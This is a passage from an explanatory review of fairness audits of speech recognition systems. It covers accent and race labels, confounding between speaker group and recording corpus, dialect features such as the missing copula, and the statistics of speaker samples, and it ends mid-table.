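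Herron and colleagues criticise the "Asian" category for putting people from South Asia together with people from East Asia. Hindi and Korean speakers learn English from very different starting points. If software misunderstood 10% of requests from one half of the category and 30% from the other, the average of 20% would describe neither half. Sonos filled in the separate ethnicity field for only a small portion of the speakers, so an auditor can't check whether the regional groups have the same ethnic mix.

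Sekkat and colleagues passed each recording through an ASR model and then through a second model that identifies what the user wants. They counted how often the final interpretation was exactly right, rather than comparing WERs. A missing "the" does no harm by this measure, but a wrong song title makes the whole request count as a failure. This is closer to what users notice, although the second model may cause some of the failures.

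They published the results as odds, the number of successes per failure. Odds of o correspond to a success rate of o / (1 + o), so the Asian group's odds of 3.37 give a rate of 3.37 / 4.37 = 77.1%. The same calculation gives the following rates for the other groups.

| Group | Test recordings | By women | Requests understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 5,228 | 62% | 77.1% |
| Latino | 9,408 | 66% | 79.5% |
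| New England | 6,934 | 67% | 90.7% |
| Midland | 12,554 | 63% | 90.9% |
| Southern | 15,546 | 55% | 91.0% |
| Western | 13,849 | 61% | 91.0% |
| Mid-Atlantic | 18,550 | 57% | 91.3% |
| Inland North | 12,435 | 52% | 92.2% |

The system failed on 23% of the Asian group's requests and on 8–9% of those from the American regions, which is a large gap. Sekkat and colleagues describe requests from the American regions as about three times as likely to be understood as those from Asian speakers, but three is the ratio of the odds. The probability of being understood was only about 1.2 times as high.

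The system correctly interpreted 89.6% of men's requests and 89.1% of women's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017) when no other attributes were controlled for. Sekkat and colleagues' conclusion about gender changed when they controlled for dialectal region, which they identified as a confounder.

The table shows that women made 59% of all test recordings but 64% of those in the two non-native groups. If the system had been equally accurate for men and women within every group, men would still have scored 0.44 points higher from this imbalance alone. The actual gap was 0.49 points, so the mix of groups explains about nine-tenths of it. A company that saw only the first result might have paid to record more women when the system's real weakness was with non-native speakers.

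Controlling for age, gender or ethnicity did not change the conclusions about differences between dialect groups, although the ethnicity check could include only speakers whose ethnicity Sonos had recorded. Age and region also interacted, meaning that the difference between age groups varied by region.

Herron and colleagues object that the analysis treats each recording as independent evidence. The 94,504 test recordings come from at most 1,038 people, and software that mistranscribes a person once is likely to do so again. The p-values are therefore too small, which matters most for narrow gaps such as the one between men and women.

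Saha and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over speakers. They tested two systems that turn speech into phonetic symbols instead of words, and found similar error rates for men and women. The Latino and Asian groups had significantly higher error rates than speakers from nearly every American region. The gap between native and non-native speakers thus also appeared with different software, a different measure and a different statistical method.

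This is good support, but it is not entirely independent, because Saha and colleagues generated the "correct" phonetic symbols from the written text. A system that faithfully transcribes an accented vowel can therefore be marked wrong. When they repeated the analysis without penalising swaps between similar sounds, the gaps shrank but remained. The order of the two non-native groups is less certain. The Asian group had the worst result in Sekkat and colleagues' test, but one of the two phonetic systems did significantly worse on the Latino group.

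The six American regions hardly differ from one another in either analysis. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (2026) merges them into one "native" group, partly to avoid treating chance imbalances between them as meaningful.

*Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* also leaves out the oldest age group, because that category runs from 55 to 100 and so combines people in late middle age with the very old. These choices lose some detail, but the table suggests that merging the regions loses little.

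### Consent, cost and control over the words

Fair-Speech's participants explicitly agreed that researchers could use their recordings and personal details. Meta replaced their names with numbers, and annotators flagged identifying information in the recordings. Anyone can obtain the dataset, but users must agree not to develop models that predict the labels, such as software that guesses a caller's ethnicity. They are allowed to measure how a model's accuracy varies with the labels. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), for instance, trains its models on other data and uses Fair-Speech only to test them.

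Sonos requires researchers to fill in a form and forbids commercial use of its recordings, which means a company could not use them to check a product before launch. Researchers may republish the dataset only unmodified and under the same licence, so they cannot share a version with corrected transcripts or finer labels.

For *AfriBED* (2026), a dataset for African languages, 205 unpaid students read translated sentences aloud. *AfriBED* assigned each block of 50 sentences to at least three people, so an auditor can compare speakers on identical words. Reading also saves money because the sentence serves as the transcript. However, students are mostly young and well educated.

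Meta's Casual Conversations v2 is a video dataset with both read and unscripted speech. Porgali, Albiero and colleagues count 5,567 paid participants in seven countries. According to Meta (2023), participants either read a paragraph from Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* or answered one of five set questions in their own words. If a gap in recognition accuracy between two groups appears in the answers but not in the reading, word choice is a likely cause, though people also pronounce words differently when they read.

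| Dataset | Speakers | Paid | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-Speech | 593 | Yes | Speakers' own, in response to broad prompts |
| Sonos | 1,038 | Yes | Requests to a music assistant |
| Casual Conversations v2 | 5,567 | Yes | A set paragraph or free answers |
| AfriBED | 205 | No | Set sentences |

An auditor with a fixed budget also has to choose between recruiting more people and collecting more recordings from each person. Herron and colleagues point out that extra recordings per person soon stop helping, because they don't reduce the sampling error that comes from differences between people. Suppose speakers' true WERs have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the WERs of one person's recordings have a standard deviation of 30 points around that person's average. Going from Fair-Speech's 45 recordings per speaker to Sonos's 164 would then reduce the standard error of a group's average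 by only 3%, while doubling the number of speakers would reduce it by 29%.

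## Comparing Black and white speakers recorded in different corpora

The best-known fairness audit of speech recognition combined two existing collections of interviews, one with Black speakers and one with white speakers. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran recordings of 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. Companies update such systems continually, so these figures are out of date. But later researchers have copied the design, which has a weakness that more recordings from the same two collections would not fix.

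### How the 2020 study worked

The Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of interviews with people who speak African American English to varying degrees. Koenecke and colleagues used interviews from Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a rural and almost entirely Black community in North Carolina. The white speakers came from a similar collection, Voices of California, and lived in Sacramento or rural Humboldt County.

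Koenecke and colleagues cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee speaks. Age and gender also affect recognition, and so does length. In *Decoding disparities*, a study of patients talking with nurses at home, one Amazon system had a WER of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words but 37% on those of more than eleven. Koenecke and colleagues therefore estimated a propensity score for every snippet, which is the probability that its speaker is Black given these three attributes:

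e(x) = P(Black | age, gender, length)

Propensity-score matching paired each snippet with one from the other corpus that had almost the same score, which gave two groups with a similar mix of ages, genders and lengths. Dropping the snippets without a close match left 2,141 per group, slightly under half the original number. Liu, Veliche and Peng object in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* that matching discards informative recordings, but almost 20 hours of speech remained.

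All five systems made more errors for the Black speakers. Microsoft's system, the most accurate, had a WER of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, while Apple's, the least accurate, had 45% and 23%. The disparity was larger for very poor transcripts. When Koenecke and colleagues averaged WERs across the five systems, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets had a WER above 50%, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'. Black men had the highest WER (41%), followed by Black women (30%), white men (21%) and white women (17%).

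The published standard errors, at most 0.6 points, seem to have been calculated as if each snippet were independent, although many snippets came from the same person. A more cautious calculation uses the number of speakers. If individual WERs have a standard deviation of 15 points, which Herron and colleagues consider reasonable for Fair-Speech, the standard error of the gap is 15 × √(1/73 + 1/42) = 2.9 points. The 16-point gap is more than five times as large, so an unlucky draw of speakers does not plausibly explain it.

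Koenecke and colleagues also investigated whether the Black speakers' words or their pronunciation caused the errors. Unfamiliar vocabulary was not the reason, because 98–99% of the words that either group used appeared somewhere in each system's output. The next possibility was the language model, the part of the software that estimates which word is likely to come next. Researchers measure how well a language model predicts a text of N words by its perplexity:

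perplexity = exp(−(1 / (N − 1)) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)), summed from i = 2 to N

Perplexity is roughly the number of plausible next words at each point under a language model, so lower is better. The companies' own language models were secret, but the public model GPT-2 had a perplexity of 45 on the Black speakers' snippets and 55 on the white speakers'. So the Black speakers' sentences were slightly easier to predict, probably in part because they contained fewer distinct words.

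Koenecke and colleagues found 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said. Averaged over the five systems, the word error rate was 19% for the Black speakers and 10% for the white speakers. The researchers concluded that the acoustic models, which link sounds to words, were at fault, and that companies had probably trained them on too little speech by Black people.

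### Dialect density and the Rochester speakers

The errors varied a good deal from place to place.

| Place | Speakers | Recordings | Dialect density | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville (Black) | 21 | 2004, cassette | 0.19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC (Black) | 39 | 2016, digital | 0.088 | 31% |
| Rochester (Black) | 13 | 2016, digital | 0.047 | 20% |
| Sacramento (white) | 17 | 2014, digital | not measured | 18% |
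| Humboldt County (white) | 25 | 2017, digital | not measured | 15% |

Dialect density is the number of features of African American English in a snippet divided by its number of words. A linguist listened to 50 snippets from each of the three Black communities and counted features of pronunciation and grammar. One Princeville speaker said "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." The linguist counted three features of pronunciation, such as a "d"-like sound at the start of "that". The two features of grammar were the "done" that marks a completed change and the missing plural ending on "name". Five features in 13 words give a density of 0.38.

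In Rochester, speakers used only about one such feature every 21 words, and their WER was close to that of the white speakers in Sacramento. The comparison with Washington is especially useful because both sets of interviews are digital, date from 2016 and belong to CORAAL. It suggests that the systems had trouble with a way of speaking that some Black Americans use more than others. But 13 people cannot represent Rochester, and Koenecke and colleagues say that the pattern may be peculiar to their sample.

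The choice of towns therefore strongly affected the main result. Weighting the median for each place by its number of speakers gives about 31% for the Black speakers and 16% for the white speakers, a gap of 15 points. The same rough calculation would give a gap of 4 points if all the Black speakers had come from Rochester, and 22 points if all had come from Princeville.

### Race and corpus coincide

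Every Black speaker in the 2020 study came from CORAAL and every white speaker from Voices of California. The groups therefore also differed in their interviewers, rooms, microphones, home regions and transcribers. Let d be the errors that come from how a group speaks and r the errors that come from how a corpus was made. Then, in the simplest case,

gap = (d_Black − d_white) + (r_CORAAL − r_California)

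Because the Black and white speakers come from different corpora, the audit measures only the combined effect of speaker group and corpus. A gap of 16 points could be 16 from speaker group and 0 from corpus, or 10 and 6, and adding more speakers from the same two corpora would not show which. Propensity matching can't separate the two effects either. If an auditor added the corpus to the matching attributes, every Black speaker's snippet would have a propensity score of 1 and every white speaker's a score of 0, so no snippets could be paired.

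The test with identical phrases has the same limitation. It removes differences in wording, but the two recordings of "and my mother was a" still differ in microphone and room. The test is therefore good evidence that word choice doesn't explain the gap, but weaker evidence that pronunciation does.

Koenecke and colleagues checked some differences in transcription. CORAAL's transcribers had marked something as unintelligible in 16% of snippets, and the Californian transcribers had done so in 11%. Removing these snippets left the results nearly unchanged. The team also respelled "aks" as "ask" in the transcripts, because none of the systems would output "aks".

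Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge that the gap could partly reflect region, since the Black speakers lived in the East and the white speakers in California. They point out that WERs were similar in Sacramento and Humboldt County, two very different places, and that WER rose with dialect density. The similarity between the two California sites is little evidence of how white speakers from North Carolina would have fared. The link with dialect density is stronger evidence, but Princeville had both the highest dialect density and the only cassette recordings. They thought the difference in equipment was unlikely to affect their main results.

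### Princeville on tape and on film

Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, examined how recording quality affected the performance of OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 on a later release of CORAAL. Whisper did worst on three parts of the corpus. Two, Princeville and an older set of Washington interviews, were recorded on tape. The third, from the Lower East Side of Manhattan, was recorded digitally, but the interviewees had no microphone of their own. The WER was 56% for Princeville and 25–27% for two places in Georgia.

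Li and colleagues made a comparison within one community by using *This Side of the River*, a documentary in which Princeville residents give similar interviews, recorded with professional equipment. Whisper's WER on 316 utterances by Black residents in the film was 29.3%, about half its WER on the tapes.

This is strong evidence that something other than dialect raised the errors on the Princeville tapes, but it does not prove that the tape recorder caused the whole difference. The film features different people, and its makers may have kept the clearest passages. Residents may also have spoken more carefully on camera. The film is also on YouTube, and OpenAI trained Whisper on audio from the internet, so the training data could have included it.

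Princeville's language was also unusual. Li and colleagues trained small language models on the transcripts from each part of CORAAL, and nearly all of them predicted the Princeville text worst. Dialect and recording quality therefore both vary by place, which Li and colleagues call "confounding by provenance". An auditor who finds more errors in Princeville cannot simply attribute them to either one.

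Their study has no white speakers, so it can't show how much of the 16-point gap came from recording quality. The 2020 figures suggest that the cassettes explain only a small part of it. Leaving Princeville out of the rough calculation above reduces the gap from 15 points to 12. The Washington recordings were digital, yet their median WER was nearly twice that of the Californian ones. These figures don't show how much CORAAL's digital recordings differed from those made in California.

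Li and colleagues also trained Whisper further on CORAAL, which reduced its average WER on held-out CORAAL recordings from 34% to 27%, but its WER on the Princeville film rose from 29% to 82%. A company that retrained its model this way could report a smaller racial gap while making its product much worse for people from Princeville, one of the towns in the corpus.

### Other ways to compare the groups

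Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, repeated the 2020 design with different white speakers. These came from the Nationwide Speech Project, which recorded 60 people aged 18 to 25 from six dialect regions of the United States. Matching utterances by age, gender and length left 922 in each group. They tested four models pretrained on large amounts of untranscribed audio.

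| Model | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 28.1% | 21.3% | 6.8 |
| HuBERT | 43.7% | 29.8% | 13.9 |
| XLS-R | 52.7% | 39.0% | 13.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 52.8% | 37.2% | 15.6 |

The white speakers came from all over the country, so these results make it less likely that the 2020 gap was specific to California. Differences in recording quality may still have affected the comparison, though. The Nationwide Speech Project used a sound-attenuated booth, and the two groups' recordings still differed in quality after matching. One automatic quality rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 3.00 for the white speakers and 2.29 for the Black speakers.

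The matching did not even equalise age. Averaged over utterances, the white speakers were 19 and the Black speakers 25. Chang and colleagues appear to have paired every utterance by a white speaker with the closest available one from CORAAL, even if the two were not very close. Koenecke and colleagues' stricter rule would have dropped the poor matches but left a smaller sample.

Some errors also depend on spelling. The four models together wrote "an" for "and" 207 times and "dat" for "that" 69 times. CORAAL's transcribers use standard spelling for such pronunciations, so a model that spells a word as it was pronounced is marked wrong. This is still an error for someone who wants readable subtitles, but it differs from failing to recognise the sounds.

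A more direct solution is to take both groups from one corpus. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest, all made under the same protocol. The speakers were two men and two women from each of four self-identified groups: African American, white, Chicano (Mexican American) and Yakama, a Native American people. They all read words aloud in the frame "write ___ today", and the researchers ran about four hours of this speech through four commercial systems in 2022.

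| System | White | African American | Yakama | Chicano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |
| Mean | 15% | 20% | 21% | 23% |

Scott and colleagues describe the gaps as consistent across systems, but IBM's system had the same WER for Black and white speakers. In the 2020 study, its WERs on identical phrases were 21% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. IBM may have improved the system since then, or part of the earlier gap may have come from the recordings. The result could also be due to chance, since each group has only four people.

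With four speakers per group, the standard error of a difference is 0.71 times the standard deviation between speakers. Reading a word list is an easy task, so that deviation might be only 7 points, but the standard error would still be 5 points, as large as the average gap between Black and white speakers. Scott and colleagues report p < 0.001. A gap of this size would be that significant only if the standard deviation within each group were less than about 2 points, which seems implausibly small. The study is better designed than the 2020 one but has far too few speakers to estimate the gap. It also cannot detect problems with grammar, because everyone read the same frame.

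*FaiST* (Jahan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes its Asian American and African American speakers from podcasts and online interviews in which they state their own identity, and the dataset marks the moment when they do so. This is a reliable way to obtain self-reports without contacting anyone, although people who mention their ethnicity on air may differ from those who don't. The white speakers come from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews on YouTube, and Jahan and colleagues obtained labels for them online.

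Jahan and colleagues found racial bias in 18 ASR systems. The speakers' race again coincides with the source of their recordings, and here also with the source of their race labels. Celebrities have a lot of practice at interviews and may have better microphones than podcast guests, which could explain some of the gap. Comparing the Asian American and African American speakers would be safer, because Jahan and colleagues found and labelled both groups in the same way.

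### What the race label stands for

The 2020 study in practice labelled speakers "Black" if they had taken part in a CORAAL interview in one of three places. Linguists built that corpus to document African American English, so it is not a random sample of Black Americans. The WER of 35% therefore does not estimate how well the five systems served Black Americans as a whole.

Race is a rough proxy for an auditor who wants to know which kinds of speech cause errors. Black speakers in Princeville and Rochester have the same label, although dialect density was four times as high in Princeville. Auditors who don't know the speakers' race sometimes use a proxy for it, such as postcode, which adds another source of error. Fair-Speech avoids the problem of separate corpora and also shows a gap between Black and white speakers, but it has no dialect label.

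Race is still the right label if the auditor wants to know whether Black people get worse service. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) compared a program's ratings of Black and white tutors' teaching, based on transcripts of their lessons. With human transcripts, the program rated the Black tutors' teaching higher. With ASR transcripts, this advantage disappeared because the software had made more errors on the Black tutors' speech. A tutor who loses a good rating because of such errors is worse off whether they come from vowels, grammar or rhythm. The developer, however, needs to know the cause to fix it. In this case, training on Black speakers' recordings reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

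### Pronunciation and grammar

Several studies have tried to identify which features of African American English cause errors. Scott and colleagues mainly blame vowel pronunciation, such as saying "pin" and "pen" alike, but their published counts only weakly support this. Of the 1,854 errors Apple's system made on the Black speakers' recordings, only 13 coincided with any of the three features for which they give figures.

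*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) used a much larger sample to compare one feature of pronunciation with one of grammar. The pronunciation feature is consonant cluster reduction ("tes" for "test"), which also occurs in other kinds of English. The grammatical feature is the missing copula, the omission of "is" or "are", as in "they walking too fast".

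Researchers selected 10,036 utterances by 223 CORAAL speakers. In 4,891 of them, only a word-final consonant cluster could be reduced; in 2,706, only "is" or "are" could be omitted; and in 2,439, both were possible. The researchers compared utterances with and without each of these features, allowing for differences between speakers. All the speakers are African American and come from the same corpus, so this design doesn't need a white comparison group from another corpus.

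| System | Overall WER | Added by a missing copula | Added by a reduced cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 28.5% | 11.7 points | 0.5 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1% | 13.0 points | 2.9 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9% | 11.1 points | 1.7 points |
| Kaldi, more training data | 55.3% | 13.6 points | 0.3 points |
| Kaldi, less training data | 56.4% | 9.7 points | 0.8 points |

The table gives the effect of each feature in utterances where the other could not occur. A missing copula raised an utterance's WER by 10 to 14 points in every system, about as much as one extra error in an eight-word utterance (1/8 = 12.5%). The extra error could be the copula itself. If software turns "they walking too fast" into "they are walking too fast", the inserted word alone gives a WER of 25%. But Mojarad and Tang did not examine the output where the copula was missing, so it is unclear how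 often the systems inserted one.

Reduced clusters mainly affected how systems transcribed the word that contained them. The odds that a system transcribed that word exactly were 1.2 to 2.2 times as high when the speaker pronounced the full cluster. The effect on the whole utterance was small, and it was statistically significant only for the larger wav2vec 2.0 model, at 2.9 points.

Mojarad and Tang also wanted to know whether the two features together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, because an error on one word can make the next word harder to predict. In the utterances with both, they compared a model in which the effects simply add up with one that includes an interaction:

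WER = a + b × cluster + c × copula + d × (cluster × copula)

Adding the interaction term d did not improve the fit for any of the five systems. The estimates are imprecise, though, so the combined effect could still be up to 4 points larger or 8 points smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

The small effect of reduced clusters may be an underestimate. A program used the audio to label clusters as reduced or not, and it agreed with one human annotator on 64% of words and with another on 41%. The two annotators agreed with each other on only 60%. If many labels are wrong, each category contains words that belong in the other, which shrinks the measured difference between them.

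The copula's effect could be overestimated for the reason Li and colleagues identified. In the utterances with both features, most of the examples with "is" or "are" come from Washington interviews of 2015–2017, while the examples without either verb also come from older tapes. Mojarad and Tang's statistical models did not control for which part of the corpus an utterance came from, and they acknowledge that recording conditions may explain some of the difference. Repeating the comparison within a single set of interviews would help to settle this.

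A missing copula has a large effect, but Koenecke and colleagues found little sign that grammar caused the 16-point gap. These findings are compatible, mostly because features of grammar are much rarer than features of pronunciation. The study's linguist counted an average of 0.5 features of grammar and 3.5 features of pronunciation in a snippet of 47 words. If every feature caused exactly one error, grammar would add 0.5 / 47 = 1.1 points to the WER and pronunciation 3.5 / 47 = 7.4 points.

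Together, the two would account for about half of that gap, and for less if white speakers use some of the same features. This assumes one error per feature, which is rough but fits Chang and colleagues' results, where each additional feature went with 0.8 to 1.1 additional errors. The rest of the gap would have other sources, such as rhythm and intonation, errors that spread to neighbouring words, or differences in the recordings.

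Larger models and more training data may not remove these effects. In both pairs of related systems that Mojarad and Tang tested, the larger or better-trained one had a lower overall WER but a slightly larger penalty for a missing copula. They also cite *Connecting the Dots* (2026), which tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and found that the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking.

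## How accent labels are assigned and how far they can be trusted

An auditor who wants to know which ways of speaking cause errors needs a label more closely tied to speech than race is. For English, most auditors use accent. An accent label can come from the speaker, facts about the speaker's life, a listener or a program, and these sources often give different labels for the same person.

### Where the labels come from

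Common Voice lets speakers choose their accent from a menu. Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues (2023) instead asked speakers in *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (EdAcc) to describe their accent in their own words before recording video calls between friends. The answers named more than 40 accents. A linguist then simplified them into groups, for example from "Scottish (Fife)" to "Scottish English". When someone had written only "fluent", the linguist chose a label based on where the person had lived and which languages they spoke. Some of EdAcc's self-reported labels therefore partly reflect a researcher's judgement. Sanabria and colleagues stress that the labels are not definitive, because accent is a matter of identity as well as phonetics.

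Other datasets label accents by the speaker's first language. In George Mason University's Speech Accent Archive, everyone reads the same short passage, and the archive records their native language, their birthplace and how they learned English. L2-ARCTIC contains 24 non-native speakers, four for each of six first languages (He and Beigi, 2026, *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT*). People rarely get their first language wrong, but it is only a proxy for accent. The label "Spanish" would group someone from Madrid with someone from Lima. Sanabria and colleagues did not compare error rates for non-native speakers because they had learned English at such different ages and in such different ways.

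Nationality is even easier to obtain, at least for famous people. Estevez and Ferrer (2022), in *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents*, built the VoxAccent dataset to test software that recognises people by their voices. They used an automated Wikipedia search to find public figures' nationalities and selected 35 people from each of nine countries. For the non-English-speaking countries, they listened to each person and dropped those who sounded almost like native English speakers. They also dropped anyone who, according to Wikipedia, had grown up in more than one country. After further cuts, 159 men remained, 17 to 19 per country.

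Listening to the recordings made the labels more accurate but changed what they mean. "France" in VoxAccent means French men with a noticeable accent in English. If an auditor used these recordings to test speech recognition, the error rate for "France" would probably be higher than the rate for French people in general.

A program can also assign the label. In *Scalable Controllable Accented TTS*, Li Xinyuan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a program that other researchers had trained on radio broadcasts to predict a station's location. They drew a box on the map around each accent's home region and labelled a Common Voice clip Australian if its predicted location fell inside the Australian box.

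Each method would mislabel some people. The speakers in this table are invented.

| Source of the label | Dataset | A speaker it would mislabel |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | Common Voice | A Nigerian who picks "Southern African" as the nearest option |
| Own description | EdAcc | A woman from Delhi who has lived in London for years and writes "British", though Londoners hear an Indian accent |
| First language | Speech Accent Archive | Tunde, who spoke Yoruba first and has a Glaswegian accent |
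| Nationality | VoxAccent | A French speaker from rural Quebec, whose label is "Canada" |
| Listener's judgement | VoxAccent, after the listening check | An Italian with a slight accent whom the listeners take for a native speaker and drop |
| Program | Common Voice clips sorted by location | An American from Buffalo whom the program places in Canada |

### The Common Voice menu

The menu for English has 16 named accents and "other". The data files store the answers as short codes, which an auditor can easily misunderstand without the full wording in Mozilla Common Voice's datasheet.

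| Code | Wording on the menu | What the code obscures |
|---|---|---|
| african | Southern African (South Africa, Zimbabwe, Namibia) | Nigerians, Kenyans and Ghanaians have no option |
| indian | India and South Asia (India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka) | Pakistanis and Sri Lankans count as "indian" |
| bermuda | West Indies and Bermuda (Bahamas, Bermuda, Jamaica, Trinidad) | Jamaicans are under the name of a different island |
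| us | United States English | African American English and regional accents have no option |
| england | England English | Newcastle and Cornwall share one label |

These misunderstandings appear in published work. Li Xinyuan and colleagues label the first group "Africa" in their tables, so a reader could take a result for South Africans and their neighbours as evidence about speakers in Lagos or Nairobi.

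Until mid-2022, volunteers who wanted to state their accent had to choose from this menu. Mozilla then added a text box, and Mozilla Common Voice announced on its forum that speakers could select from the list or describe as many accents as they like in their own words. On the profile page, Mozilla describes an accent as "the way you pronounce words" and says that places and other languages can shape it. Speakers can now enter "Nigerian" or "African American English", for example.

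### What people write about their own accents

Reid and Williams (2023), in *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, studied 14,822 accent entries from version 11 of Common Voice, which includes speakers' own descriptions. They merged entries with the same meaning, such as about ten ways of writing "Midwestern United States", and split compound ones. For example, they split "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent" into "Indian", "Received Pronunciation" (the traditional prestige accent of England) and "tinge".

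This left 164 distinct accents, of which 16 were on the menu and 148 were speakers' own descriptions. Reid and Williams sorted them by the kind of information they contain. Seven accents fit more than one category, so the category counts add up to 171.

| Kind of description | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic | 112 | "Southern United States" |
| First or other language | 13 | "non-native speaker" |
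| Register | 12 | "academic" |
| Strength | 10 | "mild" |
| Quality of the voice | 7 | "sultry" |
| Named accent | 6 | "Received Pronunciation" |
| Detail of pronunciation | 5 | "heavy consonants" |
| Mixed or variable | 4 | "mix of accents" |
| Uncertainty or physical change | 2 | None quoted |

About two-thirds of the descriptions are geographic. Of these, 44 name a region within a country, 42 a country, 15 a larger area such as Eastern Europe, and 10 a city. The menu listed only countries and larger areas, so evidently many people think of their accent as more local than the options listed.

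The table counts different descriptions, not people, and most of the speakers' own descriptions were rare. "Midwestern United States", one of the most common, came from 17 speakers, and "Southern United States" came from six. Both groups are smaller than the roughly 35 speakers that Herron and colleagues calculated are needed to detect a ten-point difference.

An accent description can also cover many hours of recordings but few speakers. Li Xinyuan and colleagues report that in version 20 the label "Germany" covered 95.9 hours of speech, more than "Canada", but they counted only three speakers who used it. German is not on the menu, so these speakers presumably described their accent themselves. Any error rate for "German English" would mostly reflect these three speakers.

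Free text also allows a speaker to belong to two groups. Suppose an auditor counts the speaker with "a tinge of an RP accent" in both the Indian and the English group. The speaker's errors then affect both groups' averages, which brings the averages closer together. Counting the speaker only as Indian avoids this but ignores part of the speaker's answer. If there are enough such speakers, the auditor could report them as a separate group.

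Reid and Williams point out that the menu probably still influences what people write in the text box, since both appear in the same profile. Mozilla could measure this by showing some new volunteers only the text box. The datasheet still counts speakers only by the menu's codes and "other", so an auditor has to open the data files to see the descriptions people wrote. Reid and Williams published their code for sorting these descriptions, and Reid reports in *Common Voice and accent choice* that the same categories also worked for Kiswahili.

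### Merging accents into larger groups

Researchers often combine accents that have few speakers. In *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition*, Kim, Lu and colleagues (2024) merged 14 Common Voice accents into eight (US, Canadian, English, Scottish, Irish, Australian, Indian and Asian) because some had only a few hours of recordings. The "Asian" group had 53 speakers in the test data, presumably from the Philippines, Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore.

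Other schemes group accents even more broadly. *AccentCL* (Tseng, Quamer and colleagues, 2026) uses five regions, one of which combines Scottish, Welsh and Irish speakers with English ones. *Voxlect* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the nations of the British Isles but puts Finns in the same "other" category as Africans from outside South Africa. Both teams wanted to train programs to recognise accents, and such programs need plenty of examples of each category. An auditor who borrows one of these schemes may hide the differences the audit was meant to find.

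Here is an example with invented numbers. An audit has 120 speakers in an "Asian" group. Of these, 90 are from Singapore and have an average WER of 8%, while 30 are from Hong Kong and have an average of 20%. The average for the merged group is

(90 × 8 + 30 × 20) / 120 = 11%

If American speakers in the same audit also have a WER of 11%, the auditor will report no gap between Asian and American speakers. Yet speakers from Hong Kong have nearly twice the Americans' error rate, while the rate for speakers from Singapore is lower than the Americans'. The merged average also depends on how many people volunteered from each place. With 30 speakers from Singapore and 90 from Hong Kong, the same software would average 17%.

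Merging the two subgroups wasn't necessary in this example. If individual WERs have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the subgroups has a standard error of 15 × √(1/90 + 1/30) = 3.2 points. The 12-point difference is almost four times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 18 and 6 speakers, the standard error would be 7.1 points and the same difference could easily be due to chance. Merging would then give a more stable average, but the two groups may have little in common, so reporting both with their uncertainty would be more informative.

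Tseng and colleagues also make a linguistic argument for merging. They object to labels that follow national borders, because the accents of the American South and Northeast often differ more than American and Canadian accents do. This is a good reason to group Americans with Canadians, but it is equally a reason to separate Southerners from Northeasterners. Their "North American" category does not separate them, and Common Voice's menu provides no way to do so.

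### How consistent are self-reports?

Researchers could test self-reports directly by asking the same people about their accent twice, some months apart, or by asking people who grew up together. Nobody seems to have published such a test for Common Voice. Mozilla has volunteers check every transcript, but no one checks the accent labels, as Reid and Williams note.

Indirect evidence suggests that some non-native speakers choose a mainstream label. Li Xinyuan and colleagues call this a main weakness of the Common Voice labels. Kim and colleagues listened to a sample of "US" clips that their program had grouped with Indian ones, and judged that all of them were closer to Indian accents. They do not give the number of clips, and they deliberately sampled suspicious ones, so their result does not show how common the problem is. They think the labels reflect where people live. Common Voice asks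 about accent, not residence, but a non-native speaker who has lived in Texas for twenty years may well consider "United States English" the right answer.

Such labels change the measured gap. Let a and b be the true average WERs for two accents, and let p_A and p_B be the shares of speakers in each labelled group who really have that accent. If every mislabelled speaker belongs to the other group and is typical of it, then

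measured gap = (p_A + p_B − 1) × (b − a)

If the true average error rates are 8% for speakers with US accents and 20% for speakers with Indian accents, the gap is 12 points. If 10% of the speakers labelled "US" really have Indian accents and all the "indian" labels are right, the measured gap is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 points. If only 70% of the labels in each group are right, the measured gap falls to 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 points.

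An audit may also overestimate the gap if mainly people with slight Indian accents choose "us", because those left in the Indian group then have stronger accents than average. A better label would help, and so would asking speakers how strong they think their accent is.

### How well do listeners agree?

For each accent, Li Xinyuan and colleagues recruited 15 people in the country concerned to rate real Common Voice clips from 1 to 5 on how closely the speech matched the way locals speak English.

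| Accent label | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Philippines | 3.57 |
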